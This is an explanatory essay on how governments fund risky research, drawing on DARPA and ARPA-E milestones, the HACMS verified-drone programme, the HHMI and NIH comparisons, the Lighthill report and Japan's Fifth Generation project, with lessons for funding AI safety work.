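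If there are ten bad proposals for every good one, letting any single reviewer approve a proposal means funding about four bad ones for each good one. At the Alignment Project's average of £450,000 a grant, each good proposal would cost about £2.3 million. Requiring two votes would cut that to about £1 million but leave nearly four-fifths of the good proposals unfunded. For small grants, the one-vote rule may well be worth the extra money. With awards the size of LawZero's, the same rule would mean spending about C$1.5 billion to find one design that works, so a government making awards that large needs a way to end the bad ones early.

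## DARPA and ARPA-E: milestones and early cancellation

DARPA and ARPA-E, two American agencies, fund risky projects, watch them closely and end some of them early. The United States set up DARPA, its defence research agency, in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Congress created ARPA-E in 2007 to do similar work on energy, and ARIA later adopted this model for Safeguarded AI.

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model works. Both agencies hire scientists and engineers as programme directors, usually for three to five years. A new director at ARPA-E spends up to 18 months finding a neglected technical problem and designing a programme around it. The programme might give ten teams $3 million each, and it usually has a numerical target. For example, an electricity storage programme funded only designs that might cost as little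 as $100 per kilowatt-hour.

The director then chooses the teams, agrees milestones with them and reviews their progress every quarter. By law, ARPA-E's directors must also recommend ending or restructuring projects when necessary, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

At DARPA, every proposed programme has to answer eight questions written by George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. In paraphrase, DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* asks:

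1. What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
2. How do people do it now, and where do their methods fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would care, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What tests, halfway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

An applicant with an unproven idea can answer all eight questions, because they require reasons and tests but not a demonstration. The questions are weaker on adoption and timing. A team can name people who would benefit from a safer AI without showing that any company would install it. The team can also promise a result in six years without considering how much other AI will have changed by then.

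### HACMS and the drone that attackers couldn't take over

DARPA's HACMS programme, which used formal verification to protect vehicles from hackers, shows what this funding model can do. Researchers had promised for decades that verification would produce software without exploitable bugs, but they had not achieved this for software complex enough to be useful. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that the idea deserved another try because computers were faster, and so were the programs that do the routine logical work in a proof. The best such program from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, while the best from 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine.

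Two existing pieces of verified software also gave DARPA some confidence. They were the operating system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert, which translates code into instructions for a chip. Nobody had yet built a verified vehicle, but DARPA could see that two important components worked.

The researchers who worked on aircraft began with a small quadcopter drone and applied what they learned to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. Before the researchers changed anything, DARPA gave a team of professional hackers six weeks with the programme's vehicles and their documents and source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take over the quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

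HACMS had three 18-month phases. At the end of each, the hackers checked whether the vehicles still worked and tried again to break into them.

In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language designed to prevent common memory errors. They proved that the drone would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. They also proved that it would eventually act on any valid command that reached it, since a drone that ignored every message would be secure but useless. The hackers had six weeks and all the source code but could not break in remotely.

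In a harder test during the second phase, the researchers added an unverified camera application running on Linux and used seL4 to separate it from the critical software, because engineers can rarely replace all the software in a vehicle. DARPA gave the hackers full control of the Linux side, as if they had already broken in. After six weeks, they had found no way out of it and no way to disrupt the vehicles. During one flight, they attacked from inside the quadcopter and destroyed the camera application, but the drone kept flying normally. The helicopter flew with HACMS software 18 months earlier than planned, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

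In the third phase, the researchers added verified software to keep each vehicle inside a set area. In the final demonstration, the helicopter stayed inside its area both when a maintenance worker loaded malicious software and when a camera came with malicious software already installed.

These results are impressive, but they were reported by Fisher, who led the programme, and co-authors who worked at DARPA. Six weeks without a break-in also doesn't show that no attack exists. The programme assumed working hardware and no physical tampering, and the proofs offered no protection against radio jamming.

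The compiler CompCert shows how a wrong assumption can undermine a proof. In 2011, the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including a few in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a section the proof didn't cover and in the hardware model the proof relied on. Regehr's tests found no errors in the section the proof covered, but they found errors in the corresponding section of every other compiler tested.

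### Why a drone was easier than a general AI

The HACMS researchers could write precise rules, such as "discard any message without valid credentials", and a computer can check a proof that software follows such a rule. Even for ordinary software, the work grows when the rule is harder to state. The CompCert compiler took only three person-years, partly because its rule is easy to state: the translated program must do what the original did. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code but took 13 person-years, 11 of them for the proof. Fisher and colleagues suggest that one reason is that nobody can state concisely what a correct kernel should do. Stating what a general AI should do when somebody asks it for advice would be far harder.

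The researchers could also rewrite the software to make it easier to verify. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing code, because programmers who know they will need a proof can make choices that simplify the proof. An AI company has much less control over a frontier model's internal workings, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from training.

The Linux test is the closest parallel to a gatekeeper for AI because it protected a vehicle from software nobody trusted. But the drone could fly without its camera application, whereas an AI that runs a power grid has to affect the grid to be useful. The software that kept the helicopter in its zone is a better model because it limited the vehicle's actions without cutting off the controls. It worked because engineers could define the zone exactly on a map.

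### How ARPA-E's directors chose projects

DARPA has rarely let researchers study its internal records, but ARPA-E gave Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney access to its own. Their 2024 paper, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, analysed 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015. Most had two to four outside reviewers, who gave scores from 1 to 5. Directors read the reviews but didn't have to follow them.

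About half of the completed projects in the study would not have been selected if ARPA-E had ranked proposals by average score. An extra point on the average still raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points. When two proposals had the same average, directors tended to prefer the one its reviewers disagreed about more. A high score from one reviewer helped a proposal, while a low score from another did little harm. This difference between high and low scores is a more reliable finding than the general preference for disagreement, which was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews.

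Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even after accounting for the scores. In interviews, ARPA-E staff said directors wanted a mix of technical approaches in each programme. An outside reviewer who sees only a few proposals can't easily judge what would add to that mix.

Goldstein and Kearney looked at 165 completed projects, which had received $393 million in total. By the end of 2015, 45% had produced a scientific paper and 42% a patent application. About a third had attracted private investment, formed a company or made some other progress towards the market. Projects with low average scores did about as well as the others.

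But the sample is too small to rule out an important difference. After adjusting for the programme, the type of organisation and the size of the award, low-scoring projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a paper, with a margin of error from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Projects with an especially critical reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, one of the few statistically significant differences.

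The data also can't show whether the directors chose better than a panel would have, because nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have achieved. Papers and patents are early signs of progress in a field where new technology can take decades to spread. The study left out projects that were still running at the end of 2015, so it probably missed many of the longer ones. Kearney disclosed that he worked for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. The results suggest that funding proposals with divided reviews did no obvious harm in the short term, but they are not evidence that doing so leads to more breakthroughs.

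### How often ARPA-E stopped projects

ARPA-E's directors rate every project each quarter. Green means it is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed major ones and may not recover. The National Academies examined these ratings using Goldstein and Kearney's data and found that only 7% were red, but 39% of projects had at least one red quarter.

Early cancellation was uncommon. The National Academies' report lists 25 early endings among 440 completed projects, or about 6%, though the same chapter also gives a total of only 234 completed projects, which would make it 11%. Either way, most projects that had a red quarter continued. About a third of red projects had a better rating by the next quarter, and a rule that ended every project at its first red rating would have ended those too.

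Changes to milestones were much more common than early cancellation. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the database often missed changes to a target or a date. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why, and might then lower the target, allow more time or drop the milestone. If the team met a milestone too easily, the director might make the next one harder. On average, projects gained $200,000 and half a year, so active management more often led to extra support than to early cancellation.

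*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that directors responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that had their time or money cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Directors may have correctly picked out the weaker projects, but cuts also disrupt a team's work and may have caused part of the difference.

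Because directors served fixed terms, 70% of projects had at least one change of director. The National Academies found no link between a change of director and early cancellation, even though a new director might find it easier to stop a project someone else had chosen. They also found no evidence that these changes harmed projects.

### The case for patience

In 1980, Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. When he applied for renewal four years later with strong results, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize in medicine. A programme director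 who held him to milestones for the other two projects would probably have stopped him.

People remember Capecchi because his gamble worked, so his story is weak evidence of how often such gambles succeed. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides better evidence. It compares scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists who depended mainly on grants from the NIH and other funders. HHMI usually appoints scientists for five years at a time and lets them change direction. If it doesn't renew an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other money. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project.

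Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, weighting the second group to resemble the first before appointment. They estimated that HHMI's support led to 39% more papers, and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1%. The HHMI scientists also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. One would expect more great successes and more failures if the scientists were taking bigger risks.

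The two groups published at similar rates for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A reviewer at three years could easily have concluded that the extra freedom had achieved nothing.

The comparison has weaknesses. HHMI didn't choose scientists at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new. Its scientists also had more money and published no more papers per dollar than those with NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to less exceptional scientists.

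HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second, so about 39% of these scientists lost their support within two terms. That is far more than the 6% to 11% of projects that ARPA-E ended early. The figures aren't directly comparable, because ARPA-E's projects usually finish within about three years. But they suggest a funder can encourage risky work and still stop a lot of it, if the funder waits long enough and gives people time to find something else.

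### When early cancellation helps

The threat of cancellation can change which projects people propose. Suppose a team can choose between two designs for safer AI. The cautious design has a 90% chance of passing a review after one year, but only a 2% chance of leading to an important advance. The bold design has a 40% chance of passing. If it were never cancelled, it would have a 15% chance of leading to an important advance, including 5 percentage points from cases where it starts too slowly to pass the review.

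If the funder stops every project that fails the review, the bold design's chance falls from 15% to 10%. That is still five times the cautious design's 2%, so the funder should want the bold one. But the team's leader has salaries to pay and may choose the cautious design. If the funder promised to pay salaries for a year after any cancellation, the team might take the risk.

Gustavo Manso, who co-wrote the HHMI study, has modelled this problem mathematically. In his model, a funder can encourage exploration better if it commits to continuing after poor early results, even when stopping would make sense by then. This is the main argument against cancelling early, because stopping one project to save money can make future applicants more cautious.

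*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) found that the NIH was markedly less likely to renew risky grants than safer ones. The gap was larger in newer fields and for inexperienced researchers. This suggests that researchers have reason to worry about losing funding if they take risks.

DARPA's history is harder to interpret. Tony Tether, its director from 2001 to 2008, made more use of milestones that a team had to meet to keep its project going. According to *Funding Breakthrough Research*, university researchers' share of DARPA's money fell by half in those years. But Tether also moved the agency towards more applied work, which may explain the fall.

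The same paper offers a partial answer to Manso's concern. At DARPA and ARPA-E, the programme director takes the risk of choosing an unusual goal and several ways to reach it. The director can then stop one approach and move its money to another without giving up on the goal. This works best if an early test gives a clear answer and the researchers can move to other work. It works poorly for a theorist who may need five years to understand how training produces misaligned AI, because a missed milestone in the first year would show little.

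LawZero plans a small test of its rewritten training data, which would suit an early milestone. It also plans to study whether a much more capable Predictor would develop hidden goals, but that work is slower and would not suit one.

### Three milestones a team could meet without progress

The ARPA model needs goals that a funder can measure. *Funding Breakthrough Research* cites the NIH's brain research initiative as a poor fit, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. The goal "make AI aligned" has the same problem. A safety team therefore has to offer narrower milestones, which it may be able to meet without making anything safer.

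Suppose a team wants two years of funding for a guardrail that checks an AI agent's commands at a water company. The team could easily get around each of the milestones below, even though they sound reasonable.

| Milestone | How to meet it without real progress | A better version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By month 6, give the right verdict on 95% of 2,000 recorded commands | If only 80 of the commands are dangerous, approve everything and score 96% | Set separate limits for missed dangers and false alarms, using new attacks written by outsiders |
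| By month 12, prove that every approved command obeys the written safety rules | Write very weak rules, or approve almost nothing | Have the company's engineers write the rules, and require the guardrail to approve at least 95% of safe commands |
| By month 24, run at two water companies for three months without a serious incident | Use the guardrail only for low-risk tasks | Use it on pump and valve commands, with outsiders sending harmful commands in a controlled test |

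The last milestone would be weak evidence even if the team did not try to game it. If a water company has a serious incident about once every ten years, two companies with no guardrail have roughly a 95% chance of going three months without an incident.

HACMS avoided many of these problems. The hackers tested the vehicles before the researchers improved them, so DARPA had a baseline. The hackers also knew how the software worked, which made it harder for a weakness to go unnoticed, and they checked that the vehicles could still do their job. An AI safety programme could do the same. This would cost more than having the team evaluate its own work, but the results would be much more useful to an official deciding whether to continue the programme.

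Even the better milestones would not show whether a guardrail that stops today's human attackers would also stop a future AI that understands the plant better than they do. If the team met all three, the government would have good evidence that the guardrail was useful to water companies, but only limited evidence that it could control a much more powerful AI.

The director would also need some freedom to change the milestones, as ARPA-E's directors often do. A team might discover after six months that it was measuring the wrong thing, and holding it to the original target would then waste money. But if the director lowers the target each time the team misses it, the project can appear to be on track until the money runs out. Publishing the original milestones beside the revised ones, with the reason for each change, would make repeated lowering much easier to notice.

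## The Lighthill report: Britain cuts AI research in 1973

DARPA and ARPA-E stop individual projects but usually keep working towards the same goal. In the 1970s, Britain instead gave up on much of AI research. The Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities, lost confidence in basic AI research after the mathematician Sir James Lighthill told it that 25 years of work had made no progress towards a generally intelligent machine.

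The council asked Lighthill for a report because applications for AI grants were increasing and came from so many disciplines that it wanted an overall view. It was also worried about the cost of computers. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, both wanted expensive American machines. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) adds that the researchers at Edinburgh were quarrelling over administrative work and access to equipment.

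Lighthill was an expert on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, and the council said it wanted an outsider's unbiased view. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) found that Lighthill worked on the report for 39 days and charged £491.40. It also found that the council had given him a preliminary steer, so he was less independent than he appeared.

### What Lighthill objected to

The council published his survey alongside replies from four British researchers, and the whole exchange is in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

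| Category | Aim | Examples | Lighthill's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: Advanced automation | Replace people in particular tasks | Reading print, translation, factory assembly | Worth supporting, though disappointing |
| B: Building robots | Find general methods and form a "bridge" between A and C | Hand-eye machines, chess, stacking imaginary blocks | Failing |
| C: Computer-based study of the nervous system | Understand how people and animals think and perceive | Models of vision and memory | Worth supporting, though disappointing |

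A "robot" in category B could be just a program. Lighthill thought this work was worthwhile only if it helped the other two categories, and he saw little sign that it did. More general programs tended to perform worse. The successful programs contained a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. DENDRAL, for example, could work out the likely structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements because its designers had studied the chemistry in detail.

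Lighthill blamed many of the failures on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search. If a program has n choices at each of r steps, it has n<sup>r</sup> sequences to check. If a robot rearranging blocks has ten possible moves at each step, a heuristic, or rule of thumb, might reduce them to the three most promising.

| Steps | Time to check every sequence, 10 moves per step | Time with 3 moves per step |
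| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.1 seconds | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 3.2 million years | 58 minutes |
| 30 | 32 quadrillion years | 6.5 years |

If a computer had to check all ten moves at each step, making it a thousand times faster would let it search only three steps further in the same time. The heuristic helps much more than the added speed, but the search still becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Lighthill also pointed out that people had to supply the heuristics, so he gave those people most of the credit for any intelligence the machine showed.

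### The researchers' replies

John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, thought Lighthill had left out the main subject. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* describes AI as the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. A chess player has to look ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". On this view, category B was a science in its own right, and it made no sense to judge it only by what it did for automation or brain research.

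Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers use wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, which can then explain both aircraft and birds. Michie wanted a similar theory of intelligence, though he admitted that it was still primitive. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that the B in Lighthill's category B should stand for "basic research". He argued that people working on practical automation had to take the cheapest route to a result and seldom had time to develop general ideas.

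McCarthy and Sutherland replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics to deal with it. This answers the suggestion that researchers had overlooked the problem, but doesn't show that they could solve it. Sutherland conceded that nobody could yet make a program invent its own heuristics, and said it was too early to know how far the existing approach would go.

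McCarthy had a better answer to another of Lighthill's examples, an automatic landing system that Lighthill had praised for using ordinary control engineering and satisfying regulators that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy pointed out that the system relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway. That was a different and easier problem than finding a dirt strip by sight and avoiding the cows on it, which would need AI.

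Some researchers agreed with Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly shared his view and doubted that there were many general principles to find. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh himself, also sided with Lighthill on most points, although he had some sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic AI.

The BBC televised the dispute in 1973, when Lighthill argued at the Royal Institution that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. The programme text, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, lists Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory as the other speakers. In his notes for the event, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy asks why anyone should call the field a failure after 25 years when human-level intelligence might take much longer.

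In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalled comparing AI with turbulence, which physicists had studied for a century without fully understanding. Lighthill, a leading authority on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. The BBC left out this reply. In a letter to the producer, McCarthy (1974) called the editing fair but regretted the omission, because the reply would have helped viewers judge how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. Physicists kept studying turbulence and made considerable progress.

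### What Britain cut and what survived

In the published version of his report, Lighthill made no costed recommendations and named no British projects to close. According to Bushell, money for basic AI research dried up quickly afterwards. An overview published with the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that affected both universities and the council and lasted almost a decade. Neither account gives a total for the cuts.

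Some work continued, particularly where researchers could present it as automation or the study of the mind. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974 and worked on computer vision, supported by a Royal Society professorship until 1988. Edinburgh also kept an AI group, though Michie lost influence there.

By 1982 official attitudes to AI research had changed. Agar reports that Needham, who had largely agreed with Lighthill nine years earlier, co-wrote a review that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. That September, researchers met and drew up plans for "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs that apply stored expert knowledge to a particular subject. These plans became part of the Alvey programme, a national computing effort that began in 1983, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Government and industry put about £350 million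 into the programme, some of which went to AI.

When funding returned, it therefore went to work similar to the knowledge-heavy programs that Lighthill had said worked. McCarthy thought the Alvey programme repeated Lighthill's mistake by ignoring the science and chasing short-term engineering goals. In 1990 he predicted that the expert systems of 2010 would owe little to such projects.

### The American cut to machine translation

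The United States had already cut funding for one branch of AI. In 1966, after the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation, the National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) found that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Federal support largely disappeared for more than a decade, although the committee had recommended further research in computational linguistics and better tools for translators.

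ALPAC had firmer evidence for its decision than Lighthill did, because it could compare machine translation with human translators on cost and quality. A funder that wanted usable translations had good reason to stop paying for the machine systems. Needham agreed that machine translation had failed as a technology, but he objected to people who dismissed it as worthless research. People working on it had recognised early that a computer can't finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it considers the meaning. Sutherland had credited AI with that idea, but Needham had come across it in work on language 16 years earlier.

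Later events support both parts of Needham's judgement. The US Air Force began using a translation program called Systran in 1970, and from 1977 a Canadian system translated weather forecasts, which have a small vocabulary and simple sentences. Good translation of ordinary text came only in the 2010s, with very different methods that learn from huge collections of text. More money for the systems of 1966 would probably not have produced good translation much sooner, but continued research on language might have.

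### Was Lighthill right?

On the evidence available in 1972, Lighthill was largely right about the methods. The best programs could handle a table of blocks, and he had good reason to doubt that the same techniques would work in a much larger world. He examined the strongest counterexample, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about blocks, and noted that even this limited conversation needed a large computer and ran slowly.

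Lighthill's case against basic research was weaker. Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but not asked for their views, and had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot work. Lighthill also speculated that men built robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. Sutherland replied that this has nothing to do with whether the research is any good. Most importantly, Lighthill never explained why a general study of intelligence had to prove its value through other subjects within 25 years.

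The table compares his assessments with what happened.

| Task | Lighthill in 1972 | By 2000 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Programs play like experienced amateurs | A computer had beaten the world champion | Programs have taught themselves to play better than any person |
| Reading handwriting | Seems completely out of reach | Banks used machines to read cheques | Routine |
| Recognising ordinary speech | Large sums wholly wasted | Shops sold dictation software | Routine |
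| Translation | Poor prospects for commercially valuable programs | Useful for narrow subjects and rough drafts | Widely used for ordinary text |
| General systems that learn from a large store of knowledge | Unrealistic before 2000 | None | Frontier models |

Lighthill was too pessimistic about several narrow tasks but right about general systems, at least until 2000. He refused to base any decision on what might happen after then. This kept him from wild speculation, but it also meant he gave no weight to research that would take 40 years to produce results.

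The chess result supports Lighthill more than it first appears to. McCarthy thought master-level play would require programs that could recognise the patterns behind "chess ideas", and he lost a £250 bet that programs would improve enough by 1978. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on very fast search and on people's judgements about what makes a good position, much as Lighthill had described.

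Lighthill's opponents were right that AI had a future, but they didn't know which methods would work either. McCarthy put much of his hope in mathematical logic, whereas today's frontier models are neural networks that learn from data. Lighthill saw a place for speculative work on neural networks, but he put it in category C, as a way to understand the brain. A council that followed his categories could have funded an ancestor of modern AI as brain research, without recognizing AI as a field.

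Officials can therefore accept Lighthill's criticism of the methods without accepting his conclusion about basic research. Similarly, a government might refuse to fund a guaranteed safe AI system for the open internet because it decides that nobody can build the world model the system needs. It would need more evidence to conclude that research on limiting AI's behaviour was hopeless.

Sutherland had proposed a sensible middle course. He thought Britain had too few good researchers to spend £1 million on basic AI immediately. He wanted the council to send young researchers to the best American laboratories, provide one suitable computer, and support any capable individuals generously for five to seven years. This plan would have cost much less than a national programme and kept researchers available in case a better method appeared.

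### How much did broken promises matter?

Researchers' promises clearly made Lighthill's task easier. He cited letters from respected scientists saying that an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He used such claims to justify comparing earlier predictions with results. McCarthy admitted that the inventors of some general problem-solving schemes had published forecasts that proved wrong, and asked colleagues to be more cautious.

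Sutherland replied that failed forecasts do not change the scientific value of what researchers have achieved. That is true, but a funder also has to estimate future results, and it is reasonable to trust people less after they have repeatedly been wrong.

Still, overpromising was probably not the main cause of the cuts. Agar traces Lighthill's criticism to his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Category B would have failed that test even if nobody had promised a thinking machine. The cost of American computers and the quarrels at Edinburgh also gave the council reasons to hesitate. More modest forecasts might have softened the report, but they would have been hard to use to argue for funding. In 1990, McCarthy estimated that human-level AI would take between 5 and 500 years, which was honest but almost useless for government planning.

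### Did the cuts do lasting harm?

There is little evidence that the cuts did lasting harm. British AI research was already weak before them. Sutherland wrote in 1972 that much of Britain's basic AI work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. Michie disputed this, but he estimated that the American effort was at least 20 times the size of Britain's. Britain would probably have struggled to keep up even with steady funding.

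The United States doesn't provide a clean comparison either, because in the early 1970s the Mansfield Amendment required the Defense Department to fund only research with direct military relevance. This pushed American AI towards short-term projects as well. McCarthy thought that one major institution achieved far less with those projects than with its earlier, freer work. He doubted that Lighthill's report had done much harm, except to Britain's competitive position.

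Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university reorganised the work and moved Michie aside. He was not a neutral judge, and Michie was still complaining about the report in the 1980s. But a group survived at Edinburgh, which shows that the cuts didn't destroy the field.

The most plausible lasting loss is that researchers left Britain. Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate on neural networks under Longuet-Higgins at Edinburgh in 1972 and finished it despite the cuts. He later moved to the United States and then to Canada, where he did much of the work that made him famous. A stronger British field might have kept him, although the larger American field would have been attractive anyway.

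## Japan's Fifth Generation project and Canada's neural networks

Japan spent heavily on computers designed to reason by logic and got very little that anyone used. Canada, where Hinton settled in 1987, later spent far less on neural network research, which few other funders wanted, and neural networks became the basis of today's AI. People often cite Japan as an argument against funding unproven research and Canada as an argument for it, but both cases are more complicated.

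### Why Japan chose logic

By the late 1970s, Japan's computer makers had nearly caught up with their Western rivals, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted to lead instead of follow. John McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) described the resulting project as an attempt to break the habit of copying. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reports that a planning committee held well over 100 meetings between 1979 and 1981. The committee settled on a machine that would use 1,000 processors in parallel to draw conclusions from a large store of knowledge. In 1982, MITI and the manufacturers set up an institute in Tokyo, ICOT, to build it within ten years.

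The plan relied on logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer looks for a proof. Suppose a program contains the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chika's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If someone asks for Chika's grandparents, the computer finds Aiko without being told how to search. Each use of a rule counts as one logical inference.

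This seemed to suit both halves of the plan. The AI programs that had impressed even Lighthill contained a lot of expert knowledge, much of which experts could write as rules. A proof often has separate branches, which separate processors could work on at the same time. Robert Kowalski, a founder of the field, argued in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (1982) that the approach would also help with databases and with specifying software. Kazunori Ueda, who designed the project's main language, called the choice its "central working hypothesis" in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018).

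The planners had some evidence for their approach. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) dates the first version of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, to 1972. Its inventor, Alain Colmerauer, had earlier written the software used to translate Canada's weather forecasts, one of the few successes of early machine translation. But nobody had built a large parallel computer around logic, or shown that making such a computer faster would make it much more intelligent.

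Philip Treleaven of University College London thought the planners had no real alternative. He wrote in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) that neural networks had been "a good seven years away" when the planners made their decision.

### What ¥54 billion bought

MITI paid for the research in three stages. The table uses Kahaner's figures.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Budget | Aim |
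| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 1982–1984 | ¥8 billion | Basic technology |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | ¥22 billion | Small and medium-sized subsystems |
| Final | 1989–1992 | ¥24.6 billion | A complete prototype |

The final stage took four years instead of the planned three. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a slightly lower total of ¥54.15 billion, or about US$417 million.

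Formally, the project was funded in stages. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* explains that the institute planned each stage at the end of the previous one, and the budget depended on what had been achieved. The stages did allow large changes. Prolog tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another if the first leads nowhere. This is awkward with many processors, because when one goes back, others may have to discard work that relied on its choice. ICOT therefore switched to a new kind of logic language, in which a program commits to a rule once certain conditions hold and never goes back.

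The new language ran well in parallel, but it lacked the automatic search for proofs that had been a large part of logic programming's appeal for AI. *Parallel Basic Software* (Chikayama, 1994) acknowledges that this left a gap between the language and what application programmers needed. ICOT filled part of the gap with a separate theorem prover.

The project came close to its hardware goals. When it began, a typical workstation performed about 100,000 inferences a second, and the plan called for 100 million to 1 billion. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) puts the finished system at 150 million. ICOT built five models of its parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. That was about half the number planned for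 one machine, although ICOT counted about 1,000 processors in total.

### Why hardly anyone used it

The institute demonstrated programs that reasoned about law, proved theorems and analysed genetic data, but Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that none went into regular use. The manufacturers lost interest because customers had no useful applications to buy and the language was outside the mainstream. Chikayama, who worked at ICOT, adds that the hardware was experimental and its designers had not thought much about cost, that the machines couldn't run existing software written in other languages, and that new users had to learn an unfamiliar operating system.

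Ordinary computers also kept improving. Kahaner reported that the project's processors quadrupled in speed every three years. If ordinary processors improved at the same rate, a special design that started ten times faster would lose its lead in five years unless its designers kept updating it.

After the main project ended, ICOT researchers used one of their own machines to compare programs that used its special features with programs that used only the kind of instructions found in ordinary processors. On average, the two versions ran at similar speeds. The comparison slightly favoured the ordinary version, which did not have to support sharing memory between processors, but the result still suggests that much of the special hardware was unnecessary.

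Even a large and lasting lead in speed would not have produced the intelligence that the public expected. Going from 100,000 to 150 million inferences a second makes a machine 1,500 times faster, but it would add only a few steps to a search because of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had warned about. People also had to write the rules, and nobody knew how to write enough of them to cover everyday speech or a photograph.

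Computer specialists told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the project had moved away from AI towards parallel processing and logic programming. An American laboratory director quoted in the same article thought it was "pretty much on track". Both judgements were reasonable, because a team can meet a target for inferences per second without getting closer to a machine that understands people.

MITI could have learned this sooner by setting a different test at the end of each stage. For example, it could have asked whether a logic program on the new machine understood Japanese text better than the best program on an ordinary computer. If a poor result had persuaded ministers to stop in 1988, they would have saved about ¥25 billion.

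### The defenders' case

Defenders of the project say critics judge it by the wrong standard. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that its main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the international community, not making Japanese industry more competitive, and that it succeeded. ICOT gave away its software and welcomed foreign researchers. But Japan's manufacturers presumably wanted more than that in return for lending their engineers, and their disappointment is hard to explain if nobody had expected products.

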